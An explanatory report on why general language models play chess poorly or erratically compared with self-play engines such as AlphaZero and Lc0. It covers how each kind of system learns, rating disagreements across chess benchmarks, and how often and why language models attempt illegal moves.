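# Chess-playing failures of general language models, compared with engines trained by self-play

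## How do language models and chess engines each learn to play?

A general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that learns to continue text. It learns from a very large and mixed body of writing, including web pages, books and computer code. Some of that writing is chess games, because players and websites store games as plain text. General language models can therefore play chess, although the game is a small part of what they learned.

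A chess engine is a program built only for chess, and the strongest engines beat every human player. Some of them learned by playing against themselves, without using any human games. The best known of these are AlphaZero, a research system from DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source project based on the same principles. Stockfish, usually the strongest engine, grew out of an older approach based on very fast search, and researchers mostly use it to judge other players' moves.

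Language models and self-play engines both make mistakes that look strange to a chess player. Language models attempt illegal moves, such as moving a piece from a square it no longer occupies. Self-play engines cannot make illegal moves, but they sometimes misjudge a position that an amateur would get right. These mistakes may come from the games each one learned from, or from something else about how each one plays.

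### One position in two notations

Chess software stores games in two text formats. FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) describes a single board state: where every piece stands, whose turn it is, and which special moves remain available. PGN (Portable Game Notation) records a whole game as a list of moves. Here is one position, four moves into a common opening, first as FEN and then as PGN:

`r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQ1RK1 b kq - 1 4`

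`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. O-O`

A reader can reconstruct the board from the FEN line, which lists the rows from Black's side to White's, with lowercase letters for black pieces, capitals for white ones and digits for consecutive empty squares. The "b" means Black is to move. The "kq" means Black may still castle (a joint move of king and rook) on either side, but White no longer may. The dash means no pawn has just made a two-square advance that would allow an en passant capture. The last two numbers are move counters.

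The PGN line holds the same information only indirectly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes FEN as a record of a state and PGN as a record of a process, which a reader has to replay to recover the position. For example, "Nc6" gives the type of piece and its destination but not the square it came from, and "O-O" records a move of two pieces without naming either.

A language model that sees only the PGN has several things to work out before it can make a legal move, let alone a good one. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) lists them: the model must infer whose turn it is, represent the location of every piece, pick a piece that can legally move, and then move it legally.

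The example contains a trap of this sort. Black's pawn has left d7, so the knight on c6 is the only piece between White's bishop on b5 and Black's king, and the rules forbid it to move. One move earlier, with the pawn still on d7, moving the knight to d4 ("Nd4") was legal and is a known opening choice. Only the board state distinguishes the legal move from the illegal one, because "Nd4" looks about equally plausible as text in both positions.

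### Prediction, imitation and self-play

A general language model learns chess by predicting text. During training, the model receives some text and assigns probabilities to what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. When the text is a game record, the continuation is the move that somebody played. The procedure doesn't reward winning, so it trains the model to predict blunders in the record just as it does brilliant moves.

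An imitation-trained network learns in a similar way, but from chess alone. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a network trained on blitz games (a few minutes per player) that humans played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. The network receives the current board, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings, and predicts the human's move. It predicted correctly 57.1% of the time on a test set of 884,049 positions. The paper lists 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, and 52.0% for Maia-2, an earlier network built for this task. Reading games as text can evidently teach a model a lot about which moves humans play.

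A network can learn by copying the moves or judgements of a chess engine instead of a human. The networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* learned from Stockfish's evaluations of the legal moves in 10 million games, so they are not evidence about human games.

Self-play depends on search, in which the program tries out moves and replies on an internal board and evaluates the resulting positions. AlphaZero and Lc0 use Monte Carlo tree search, in which a neural network's move probabilities and evaluations determine which lines the program explores most. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and skips lines that cannot change the choice of move.

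Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started AlphaZero's network from random parameters. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the result, *v*. A search of 800 simulated lines then turns these into a better set of move probabilities, **π**, based on how often the search visited each move. The program picks its move from **π**, for both sides, until the game ends with a result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

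*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then plays the next games, which provide new training data. Training for chess took 44 million games and nine hours on several thousand specialised processors.

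Lc0 generates its games the same way, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). The network guides the search, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. However, newer Lc0 networks, including those that Monroe and colleagues describe, learn from stored self-play games of earlier networks instead of generating all their data anew, so strictly speaking they imitate a self-play engine. Neither approach trains on human moves, which is what matters for the comparison with human games.

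### Who enforces the rules

An engine cannot play an illegal move, because ordinary program code applies the rules of chess to the network's output. AlphaZero's network has an output for each of 4,672 conceivable moves (64 starting squares times 73 kinds of movement), nearly all of them illegal in any given position. Silver and colleagues set the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescaled the rest. The same code computes the positions that arise during search and determines when the game is over.

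A general language model writes free text, which may contain a legal move, an illegal move, or no move at all. No program checks this text unless the experimenter adds one. Many recent models also write reasoning text before they answer. "Reasoning effort" usually means how much of this text a model may write, and "non-reasoning" means little or none. A model can list variations in its reasoning text, somewhat as a search does, but no board program keeps them legal.

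Illegal moves are hard to compare between language models and engines. A language model that plays one has got the board or the rules wrong. An engine that plays none may still have a network that gives some probability to illegal moves, which the engine's code then removes. Comparing the number of illegal moves each system plays would partly measure that code.

### Ratings and centipawns

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength that a rating system computes from results. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. Under the usual formula a player rated *A* can expect to score

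1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

points per game against a player rated *B*, with a draw worth half a point. A player who is 200 points stronger therefore expects about 0.76. Monroe and colleagues give a rough range from 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans, and add that the numbers vary between populations of players and between rating systems. The largest networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, for instance, reached 2895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess. Nobody can set that figure directly beside a rating from an engine tournament or from slow games between grandmasters.

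Centipawn loss measures the quality of single moves rather than the results of games. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn, so an engine's score of +100 for White means that White stands about one pawn better. If Stockfish scores a position at +30 for White with best play, and White's move lowers the score to −120, the move has lost 150 centipawns. The average loss over many moves shows how accurately somebody plays, as judged by the engine. This average counts every 150-centipawn loss the same, even though such a loss may decide the game from an equal position and usually doesn't change the result when the player is ten pawns ahead.

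### What is known of the chess in training data

AI companies rarely disclose their models' training data, so little is publicly known about the chess in it. The most specific account is in an appendix to OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper about training strong models with weak supervision that used chess puzzles as one of its tests. The appendix says GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN format, limited to games between players rated 1800 or higher. It also notes that these games show the moves people played, whereas solving a puzzle requires finding the best move. The paper presented each puzzle as the list of moves leading up to it, to match the format of the training data.

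An 1800 player is a strong amateur, so the filter removed most beginners' games. It is harder to tell how strict the filter was, because OpenAI did not state the rating pool or the number of games, and an 1800 rating on a website can reflect a different standard from 1800 in tournament play.

A short post titled *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* estimates the share of chess in the training data from the text that models generate. It sampled two OpenAI models, prompted only with the marker that opens a new document. About 4% of the samples from davinci-002 were chess games, as were 1% of those from babbage-002. If the models reproduce the mix of their training data, a similar share of their training documents were games. The post notes that game records are short, so chess may make up 1% of the text or less, and that a later round of training may have added chess that the original data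 lacked.

Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, suggested that GPT-4's training data explains why only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess by November 2024. This is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, because OpenAI's statement concerns GPT-4, and the best language model at chess at the time was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The explanation assumes that the older model was trained on similar games and that other companies' models were not.

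### Blind spots, and the question under test

A blind spot is a class of positions in which a player reliably makes mistakes, and does so far more often than its overall strength predicts. If a beginner leaves pieces undefended in every kind of position, that is not a blind spot, because the beginner's rating already reflects this weakness. Some positions are hard for everybody, so the fair comparison is with players of similar strength on the same positions.

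The clearest example is KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play. It is stronger than any human, yet Hu and colleagues recall that opponents trained specifically against it beat it by leading it into serious blunders. Its strength against ordinary opponents doesn't reveal this weakness.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found a position from a master-level game in which Lc0 recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, Lc0's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0%. This is a startling error for such a strong engine, but a single bad move doesn't establish a blind spot without evidence that similar positions produce the same error.

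Self-play in particular may leave blind spots, because the network learns only from positions that its own play reaches. If it rates a good move as bad, the search rarely explores that move, few training games continue from it, and little data corrects the mistake. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that AlphaZero would sometimes try moves it rated low. This widens the range of positions, but the games still stay fairly close to the moves it rates highly.

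Human games come from many people with different habits, who gamble, panic and play openings that no engine would choose. A player that has learned from human games may therefore have fewer blind spots than one that has learned only from its own games. It may instead just have different ones, because humans also avoid whole classes of positions, and a model that copies them gets little practice there.

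Human games may not be more varied than self-play games. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet it frequently played each of the 12 most common human openings during training, so its games overlap with human games at least in the first moves. Its earliest games, played with a nearly random network, must also have contained positions stranger than any in a master database. OpenAI's filter, meanwhile, removed games by weaker players, who are the most likely to reach bizarre positions. Maia-3's human data is broader in this respect, because Monroe and colleagues resampled it to give every skill level equal weight.

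A general language model and Lc0 differ in many ways besides whose games they learned from. Lc0 receives the board, searches ahead and has its illegal moves removed, while a language model may have to reconstruct the board from a move list and then answer in free text. If their errors differ, training on human games is only one possible cause. Networks trained to imitate human players allow a closer comparison with Lc0. Monroe and colleagues used the same basic architecture for Maia-3, which learned from human moves, and for Lc0 networks, which learned from self-play. These networks still differ in strength, so a raw count of errors would not separate specific blind spots from generally weaker play.

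## How strong are general language models at chess, and why do the ratings disagree?

To find a player's blind spots, we need a measure of its general strength. For general language models, ratings differ from one scale to another. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from April 2025, is rated 758 on one scale, 1334 on another and 1948 on a third. The best models of late 2026 play roughly like strong club players. Many other models, mostly non-reasoning ones, do worse than a program that picks legal moves at random.

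### The 2023 exception

For most of 2023, ChatGPT was known for making illegal chess moves. The forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* estimated its rating at around 1000 with a good prompt, higher than most people assumed. Slatton (2023) had hoped for about the same strength from GPT-4 but did not get it. Even when given a description of the board and allowed to reason, GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead.

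On 18 September 2023 Slatton reported that a new OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at around 1800. It beat Stockfish at a level that Slatton put at 1700 and lost respectably at the next level, 2000. This was surprising because GPT-4 was more capable at most other things. Slatton attributed the difference to how OpenAI trained each model after its initial training on text. GPT-4 was a chat model, further trained to answer as an assistant. The new model was a completion model, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but which still just continued whatever text it received. Slatton gave it the PGN of a supposed grandmaster game that stopped where the next move was due.

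Four days later, *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) described a program that let anyone on Lichess play the model. On each turn, the program sent the whole game so far, under a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and took the next move from the model's continuation. Carlini gave the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king on move two, as an example of the model imitating human games. The model replied with the same terrible king move, as human players often do to join in the joke. It solved a puzzle rated 2600 but failed another whose solution was an obvious pawn push.

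*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) reports the largest of these early tests, with 878 games played on a budget of $100. The new model played 573 of them, mostly against Stockfish set to estimated ratings between 1300 and 2000, and its own estimated rating was about 1750. The chat models GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo were far less reliable. An older completion model, text-davinci-003, made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, so the completion format alone was not enough to ensure legal play.

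Acher found an illegal output in 16% of the new model's games against Stockfish, usually because the model wrote the final result instead of a move. Slatton saw no illegal moves, but had probably played too few games to see one. Someone else in Slatton's thread ran 180 games and found that 99.7% of about 8,000 moves were legal, which works out at one illegal move every seven or eight games.

### Why other models did not match it

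A year later, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was still an exception. In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty, and it was the only one that did well. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), Dynomight asked every model to act as a grandmaster and choose the next move. Dynomight restricted the open models to legal moves. OpenAI's models had ten attempts to produce a legal move, after which the program played a random one for them. A reader fairly objected that this overstated the models' ability, but it also means that they lost because of bad moves, not forfeits.

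The forum post *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists four explanations that Dynomight considered:

- Large models can play chess after their initial training, and instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some transformer architectures suit chess better than others.
- Different types of training data compete with each other.

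The evidence since then suggests that chat training mostly hides the ability rather than destroying it. In a follow-up that Willison summarises, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as the 2023 model. Most of the improvement came from adding three worked examples to the prompt and telling the model to repeat the entire game before giving the next move. A reply under Dynomight's first post points to a public experiment by an OpenAI employee, in which about 100 training examples seem to have brought the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of the completion version. *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that, even after fine-tuning on chess, gpt-3.5-turbo played much better when given the game as one block of moves than as alternating chat messages.

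None of this explains why other companies' models failed. Their untuned versions also played badly, so tuning can't have been the cause. The most likely reason is still Willison's, that OpenAI's training data contained more chess, though this is unconfirmed for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. His explanation is compatible with the one about format, because a model learns to play from the games in its training data and the format determines how much of that ability it shows.

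The remaining two ideas, differences in architecture and competition between types of data, are largely untested. Transformers trained only on chess play very well, so the architecture in general doesn't prevent strong play, but variants could still differ. If types of data compete, a model would learn chess only if chess made up a large enough share of its training data. The effect of a larger share is hard to distinguish from the effect of having more games.

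The way the model played is evidence against some readers' suspicion that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to a chess engine. The model joined in the Bongcloud and missed a trivial pawn push, which an engine would not do. Carlini also found that it solved only half as many puzzles when the moves leading up to them were implausible, whereas an engine would play equally well however the position arose.

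### The standings in late 2026

The most useful current ranking is a public leaderboard that aims to match Lichess ratings for slow games. It gives each model the FEN, a text drawing of the board, the moves so far and the model's own earlier reasoning, but no list of legal moves. A model that plays an illegal move gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The models play each other and four "anchors", programs with fixed ratings that tie the scale to Lichess. Two of these are Maia-1100 and Maia-1900, older relatives of Maia-3 that imitate human players of particular strengths. The other two are Eubos, a conventional search engine rated 2357, and a program that plays random moves, rated 400.

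These were some of the ratings in mid-November 2026:

| Player | Reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| Maia-1900 | anchor | 1816 | fixed | |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | none | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
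| Maia-1100 | anchor | 1628 | fixed | |
| o3 | not stated | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | none | 645 | 534 to 757 | 68 |
| Random mover | anchor | 400 | fixed | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | 303 | 215 to 391 | 202 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | none | −53 | −141 to 35 | 211 |

Google's models lead, so OpenAI's are no longer the only ones that can play chess. A rough conversion puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. The order at the top is uncertain because the models' rating intervals overlap.

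No other model in the ranking overtook the 2023 model until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the 2023 model is still the best of those that write no reasoning text. Progress since 2023 has come from models that reason before they move.

These ratings come from games against engines. The leaderboard's operator expects language models to do worse against people than the ratings imply, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

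### Other measures

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could get through a game at all. The model plays Black and chooses among three actions: look at the board, ask for the legal moves, or make a move. It doesn't see the earlier moves. It gets three attempts to give a valid response and ten exchanges per move, and loses the game if it uses up either. In the original 2024 version, Saplin found that no model won a game against an opponent that moved at random. In the 2025 paper, only reasoning models scored above 50% against that opponent.

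Kolasani and colleagues then played the better models against Dragon, a commercial engine with adjustable strength whose levels have estimated chess.com ratings. The best of them, o3 at low effort, reached a rating of 758, compared with 611 for the average chess.com player.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models play more than 800 games in four modes. In "bullet" the model must answer at once, in "blitz" it may reason, in "standard" a reasoning model writes out its thinking, and in "blindfold" it sees the moves but no board. No model beat Maia-1100, and o3 came closest. The paper appeared at a conference in July 2026, but the models it tested date from 2025, and the best current models rate well above Maia-1100 on the Lichess-based leaderboard.

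Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run Game Arena, which ranks language models by their games against each other. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the top two places in February 2026. Such games show which model is better, but not how either would do against a person. They may also cover a narrow range of chess. The Spectator's chess column noted that almost all the games in one set between language models began with the Sicilian Defence.

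*Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tests single moves instead of whole games. A program generated games that began with six random moves by each side and continued with Stockfish playing at varying strengths. It then picked 100 positions where the player had missed the only good move, leaving out those with an obvious capture. The model receives the FEN and may write up to a million tokens (word fragments) before it answers.

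The best model scored below 40% on the puzzles in December 2025. Five human players each tried 20 of them and scored between 40% and 75%. Their scores followed their ratings only loosely. Players rated 2035 and 2400 both scored 75%, while one rated 2265 scored 50%. Twenty puzzles are too few to separate people of similar strength. Judging from the models' results, the humans' puzzles were also about five percentage points harder than the full set, which put the humans at a slight disadvantage.

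### One model on three scales

Much of the disagreement comes from where each scale puts its zero. The ratings of o3 show this best, because all three scales also rate a random mover, and two of them rate Maia-1100:

| Scale | o3 | Random mover | Maia-1100 | o3 minus random mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM CHESS, low effort | 758 | −122 | not rated | 880 |
| Lichess-based leaderboard | 1334 | 400 | 1628 | 934 |
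| ChessArena, standard mode | 1948 | 1524 | 2220 | 424 |

The raw ratings for o3 differ by almost 1,200 points across the tests, but its ratings relative to other players are much closer. Its distance from the random mover differs by only 54 points between LLM CHESS and the leaderboard. It is 294 points behind Maia-1100 on the leaderboard and 272 behind in ChessArena.

ChessArena's ratings run high because they aren't tied to an outside scale. Every player starts at 1500, and ratings then depend only on results within the pool. A player that chose moves at random ended up at 1524, above several language models. So o3's rating of 1948 means that it was well above the pool's average, not that it plays like a person rated 1948 on Lichess.

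The gap between the random mover and Maia-1100 is also much smaller in ChessArena (696 points) than on the leaderboard (1,228). Matchmaking may be part of the reason. It favours opponents with similar ratings, so a random mover and a strong player would seldom meet, and their games would provide little evidence of the gap between them. On the leaderboard, the 400 was chosen rather than measured, because Lichess ratings go no lower. The near-agreement with LLM CHESS is therefore partly luck, and ratings near the bottom of the table depend heavily on the operator's choice.

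Anchors can also imply inconsistent ratings within a single test. Kolasani and colleagues report that o3 scored 82% against Dragon's weakest level (rated 250), 72% against level 5 (750) and 3% against level 10 (1375). These results correspond to ratings of about 550, 950 and 800 under the Elo formula, with their 35-point correction for always playing Black. The published rating of 758 is a compromise between them. A player of that strength should have scored about 94% against the weakest level and 46% against level 5.

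Some of this spread is due to chance, because o3 played only 32 or 33 games at each level. Another likely cause is that a model lost the game if its answer took longer than ten minutes, which happened with OpenAI's reasoning models. These losses lower the estimated rating most against weak opponents, whom the model would otherwise beat nearly every time. Dragon's levels may also be less evenly spaced than their nominal ratings. Acher had a similar problem with Stockfish, whose strength at a given setting depends on the version, the hardware and the time allowed.

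### Legal moves, retries and forfeits

GPT-4o's results show how much a test's rules matter, even after allowing for the anchors. Both LLM CHESS and the Lichess-based leaderboard tested the November 2024 version. In LLM CHESS, it scored 48% against the random mover over 71 games. It hardly ever won or lost, and 87% of the games reached the limit of 100 moves per side. On the leaderboard, its rating is 453 points below the random mover's, which implies that GPT-4o would score about 7% against it.

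The likely reason is that LLM CHESS gives models the legal moves on request and allows three attempts. On the leaderboard, GPT-4o has to work out the legal moves itself, and its first attempt is legal 83.5% of the time. If its second attempts fail equally often, it would forfeit on 2.7% of its moves, which would end about two-thirds of its games by move 40. A random mover never forfeits, because it chooses only from legal moves. A rating below 400 therefore doesn't show that a model's legal moves are worse than random ones.

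A list of legal moves helps some models more than others. In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues rated Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1819 with the list and 1616 without it, while GPT-4.1 in blitz mode fell only from 1686 to 1623. Kolasani and colleagues removed the list for two small reasoning models, both run at low effort and given the board as FEN. Against an opponent that played random moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63% to 37%, and o4-mini's from 95% to 87%. With 30 games in each setting, the smaller drop could easily be due to chance.

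Illegal moves matter less in puzzle tests than in full games, because each one fails only a single puzzle. This may explain GPT-4o's highest published rating. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave the May 2024 version an "adjusted Elo" of 1790 for solving 501 of 1,000 puzzles, even though 12.7% of its answers were illegal. The leaderboard's −53 is for a later version, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between the versions. But a player that finds the best move half the time and makes an illegal move about one time in eight can do well on puzzles and still almost never finish a game.

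Puzzle benchmarks also need a rule for missing answers. An October 2026 audit of Epoch AI's benchmark found that several Claude configurations often used up their tokens without submitting a move. Epoch AI released a revised version that month, which lets a model continue if its response is cut off and requires a model that has used its whole budget to give its best move immediately. Epoch AI re-ran every model it could and no longer shows the old scores, because the two versions are not exactly comparable.

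### Input and reasoning effort

The input format also affects how well a model plays. In LLM CHESS, o4-mini at low effort scored 73% against the random mover when it had to request a board drawn with chess symbols, and 95% when it received the board as FEN. Grok 3 Mini scored about the same either way. In a ChessArena test of single moves, without a list of legal moves, o3 chose one of Stockfish's top three moves 62% of the time when it was given the board and 44% when it was given only the moves of the game. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played best from a game record with no board, so no single format is fair to every model.

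Reasoning effort can matter more than the choice of model. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at high effort (51 games) and 623 at medium (34 games), a gap too large to be explained by a few lucky results. A report that names the model but not the effort setting could accurately give either rating. GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 1225 at low effort to 1507 at medium and 1587 at high. Its rating at the highest setting is 1495, a drop well within the margin of error.

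More reasoning effort doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 scores between 378 and 523 at every setting from low to the highest, up from 103 with no reasoning. Effort labels also mean different things at different companies, and some tests set their own token limits. ChessArena cut reasoning models off at 16,384 tokens per answer, while Epoch AI allows a million.

### How many games a rating needs

A good language model can use thousands of tokens on a single move, so games are expensive and most ratings are based on few of them. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is based on 13 games and has an interval about 400 points wide. Under the Elo formula, a player rated at the top of that interval would score about 91% against one rated at the bottom. Even the 376-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 is uncertain, because their intervals overlap slightly and Claude Fable 5.2 had played only 11 games.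 Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2101 at high effort is based on one game, which it lost.

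## How often do language models play illegal moves, and which ones?

On 1 December 2025, Grok 4 Fast, a reasoning model from xAI, lost to GPT-5.1 in six moves on the Lichess-based leaderboard, forfeiting the game by attempting two illegal moves. A day later, Claude Opus 4.5 lost to GPT-5.1 in the same way after 27 moves.

Such endings were even more common in ChessArena, where Liu and colleagues tested mostly weaker models. Of 1,218 games, 31.1% ended because a model failed to produce a legal move even with five retries, and only 25.2% ended in checkmate. The player that chose its moves at random won 91 games, 87 of them because its opponent forfeited.

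### Kinds of illegal move

The position from the first section, with Black to move after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. O-O, can illustrate the main kinds of illegal move.

| Kind | Attempt | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through a piece | Qd5 | Black's own pawn on d6 is in the queen's way |
| Moving a piece that is not there | d7d5 | The pawn has already left d7 |
| Exposing the king to check | Nd4 | The knight shields the king from the bishop on b5 |
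| Wrong castling | O-O | A bishop and a knight stand between king and rook |
| Unreadable notation | 1-0 | This is a result, not a move |

The second attempt uses coordinate notation, which many tests require and which gives the start and end squares. The shorter standard notation can be ambiguous. One move earlier, "Ne7" could have meant either black knight. Now it can only mean the knight on g8, because the other knight can't legally move.

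Kolasani and colleagues give two examples of illegal moves that models attempted. In the first, Black has two rooks and two bishops against a single pawn and tries to move a pawn diagonally from d5 to e4. Pawns move diagonally only when they capture, and e4 is empty. In the second, Black tries to move from b6 to c5, but the piece on b6 is a white knight, which either of two black pawns could have captured.

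The most detailed count by kind is from 2023. *Debunking the Chessboard* lists the illegal outputs behind the 16% of games that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct spoiled against Stockfish, 70 in all:

- 53 were a final result, "1-0" or the beginning of it.
- 6 were pawn promotions that did not name the new piece, such as "gxh8=".
- 5 were the beginning of a comment, of the kind that annotators add to game records.
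- 6 were actual moves that broke the rules.

Nearly all the "1-0" outputs came when the model was playing Black, usually in a lost position. Stockfish found a forced mate for White in 19 of 48 such games and a large advantage for White in another 25. The model may in effect have been resigning, but the prompt's header already gave the result as 1-0, so "1-0" was also a natural continuation of the text.

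Acher examined eight illegal moves, apparently these six and two from games with random openings. Three moved a pinned piece, which exposed the king, and three moved a piece by jumping over another. One captured the model's own pawn, and one moved a piece to a square it could not reach.

GPT-4 produced an illegal output in 30 of 94 games against Stockfish, and almost all of these were actual moves rather than other text. Twelve were king moves and half were captures. Excluding outputs that weren't moves, GPT-4 played illegal moves on about 0.64% of its turns and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on about 0.03%.

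### Failures of format

Some failures have little to do with chess. In LLM CHESS, a program searches the model's reply for one of three permitted actions. Kolasani and colleagues found that 62.1% of mistakes were replies with no valid action, and 37.9% were requests for illegal moves. Against an opponent that moved at random, non-reasoning models lost an average of 71.9% of their games by making too many such mistakes or running out of exchanges, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models.

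Another of their experiments suggests that these mistakes can make a model look much worse at chess than it is. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, completed only 62.4% of its games and scored 32.3% against the random mover. Kolasani and colleagues then had a non-reasoning model from the GPT-4.1 family write the final reply, based on proposals from DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini. This combination completed every game and scored 62.9%. GPT-4.1 alone had scored 43.8%, so its own chess ability doesn't explain the improvement. With the same help, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 41.9% to 78.9%.

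A "legal-move rate" that counts unreadable replies as failures can therefore mislead. ChessArena's figures show how much the two kinds of error differ between models. None of these models had a list of legal moves:

| Model and mode | Unreadable | Illegal | Legal | Illegal, as a share of readable moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, standard | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard | 38.5% | 9.2% | 52.3% | 15.0% |
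| DeepSeek-V3, blitz | 1.4% | 40.8% | 57.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1, blitz | 9.8% | 18.4% | 71.8% | 20.4% |

Of the four models, o3 has the lowest share of legal replies, but by far the highest share when only readable moves are counted. In a separate test on single positions, also without a list, it gave a legal move 98.0% of the time, so its unreadable replies are weak evidence of how well it knows the rules.

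### Rates in late 2026, and over a whole game

On the Lichess-based leaderboard, most of the leading reasoning models make a legal first attempt on 99% to 100% of their moves. Older and non-reasoning models vary much more. The last column shows how often each rate would produce a game of 40 legal moves in a row, if errors were independent:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Legal at first attempt | 40 legal moves in a row |
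|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 99.8% | 92% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | none | 99.6% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 99.5% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | 98.2% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | none | 97.5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | 95.0% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | minimal | 91.9% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | none | 86.9% | 0.4% |

Even a model whose moves are almost always legal can often play an illegal move somewhere in a full game. If each move is legal with probability *p*, then *n* moves in a row are legal with probability *p*ⁿ. Over 40 moves, a model with a legal-move rate of 99.5% gets through 82% of games without an illegal move, compared with 45% at a rate of 98% and only 4% at 92%. To get through nine games out of ten, it needs a rate of about 99.74%.

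Reasoning effort also affects how often models attempt illegal moves. Gemini 3 Pro's first attempt at a move is legal 99.7% of the time at high effort and 95.2% at medium. Under the same assumption, it would play a whole game without an illegal first attempt 89% of the time at high effort and 14% at medium.

A high legal-move rate doesn't imply strong play. GPT-5 at medium effort has a rate of 100.0% over 22 games but is rated only 1085, while Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867 despite more illegal attempts. A perfect rate over a few games is also weak evidence that a model reliably plays legal moves. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort has made no illegal attempts in six games. If those games averaged 40 moves, a model that attempts an illegal move 1% of the time would have about a 9% chance of matching that record.

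The same model can have very different illegal-move rates in different tests. GPT-4's first attempts are illegal 13.1% of the time on the leaderboard, but Acher found only 0.66%. Acher sent GPT-4 the game's moves as chat messages, whereas the leaderboard adds a FEN, a drawing of the board and the model's earlier reasoning. The extra material may have confused this older model.

In *Large Language Models on the Chessboard*, Kuo, Hsueh and Tsai (2023) had an early chat model, the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, play 1,000 games as Black against Stockfish, exchanging only moves. The model attempted at least one illegal move on 26% of its turns. Adding a plain English description of every piece's position raised this to 47%. Asking the model to reason before moving also raised the rate, to between 34% and 40%, because the reasoning contained many false statements about the board. In today's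 reasoning models, by contrast, reasoning reduces illegal moves.

### Why errors are not independent

The calculation for 40 moves assumes that an illegal move is equally likely on every turn of every game. If some games are much harder for a model than others, its illegal moves cluster in those games, and it plays more games without one than the formula predicts. Suppose a model plays no illegal moves in half its games and plays them on 4% of turns in the other half. Overall, 98% of its moves are legal, but 60% of its 40-move games contain no illegal moves, compared with the 45% that the formula predicts.

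Acher's results for GPT-4 don't settle how large this effect is. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.66% per move would produce an illegal output in about 27% of games averaging 48 moves. Acher observed 32%. Both figures come from the same 30 failures, so they would be close whether or not errors were independent.

In the gpt-3.5-turbo experiment, the program responded to an illegal attempt by asking the model again with the same prompt, up to ten attempts in total. If every attempt had failed 26% of the time, turns that began with an illegal attempt would have averaged about 1.4 illegal attempts. Kuo and colleagues found an average of 6.8, which is what one would expect if each retry failed about 91% of the time. So in some positions almost everything the model produced was illegal, while in most others its first attempt was legal.

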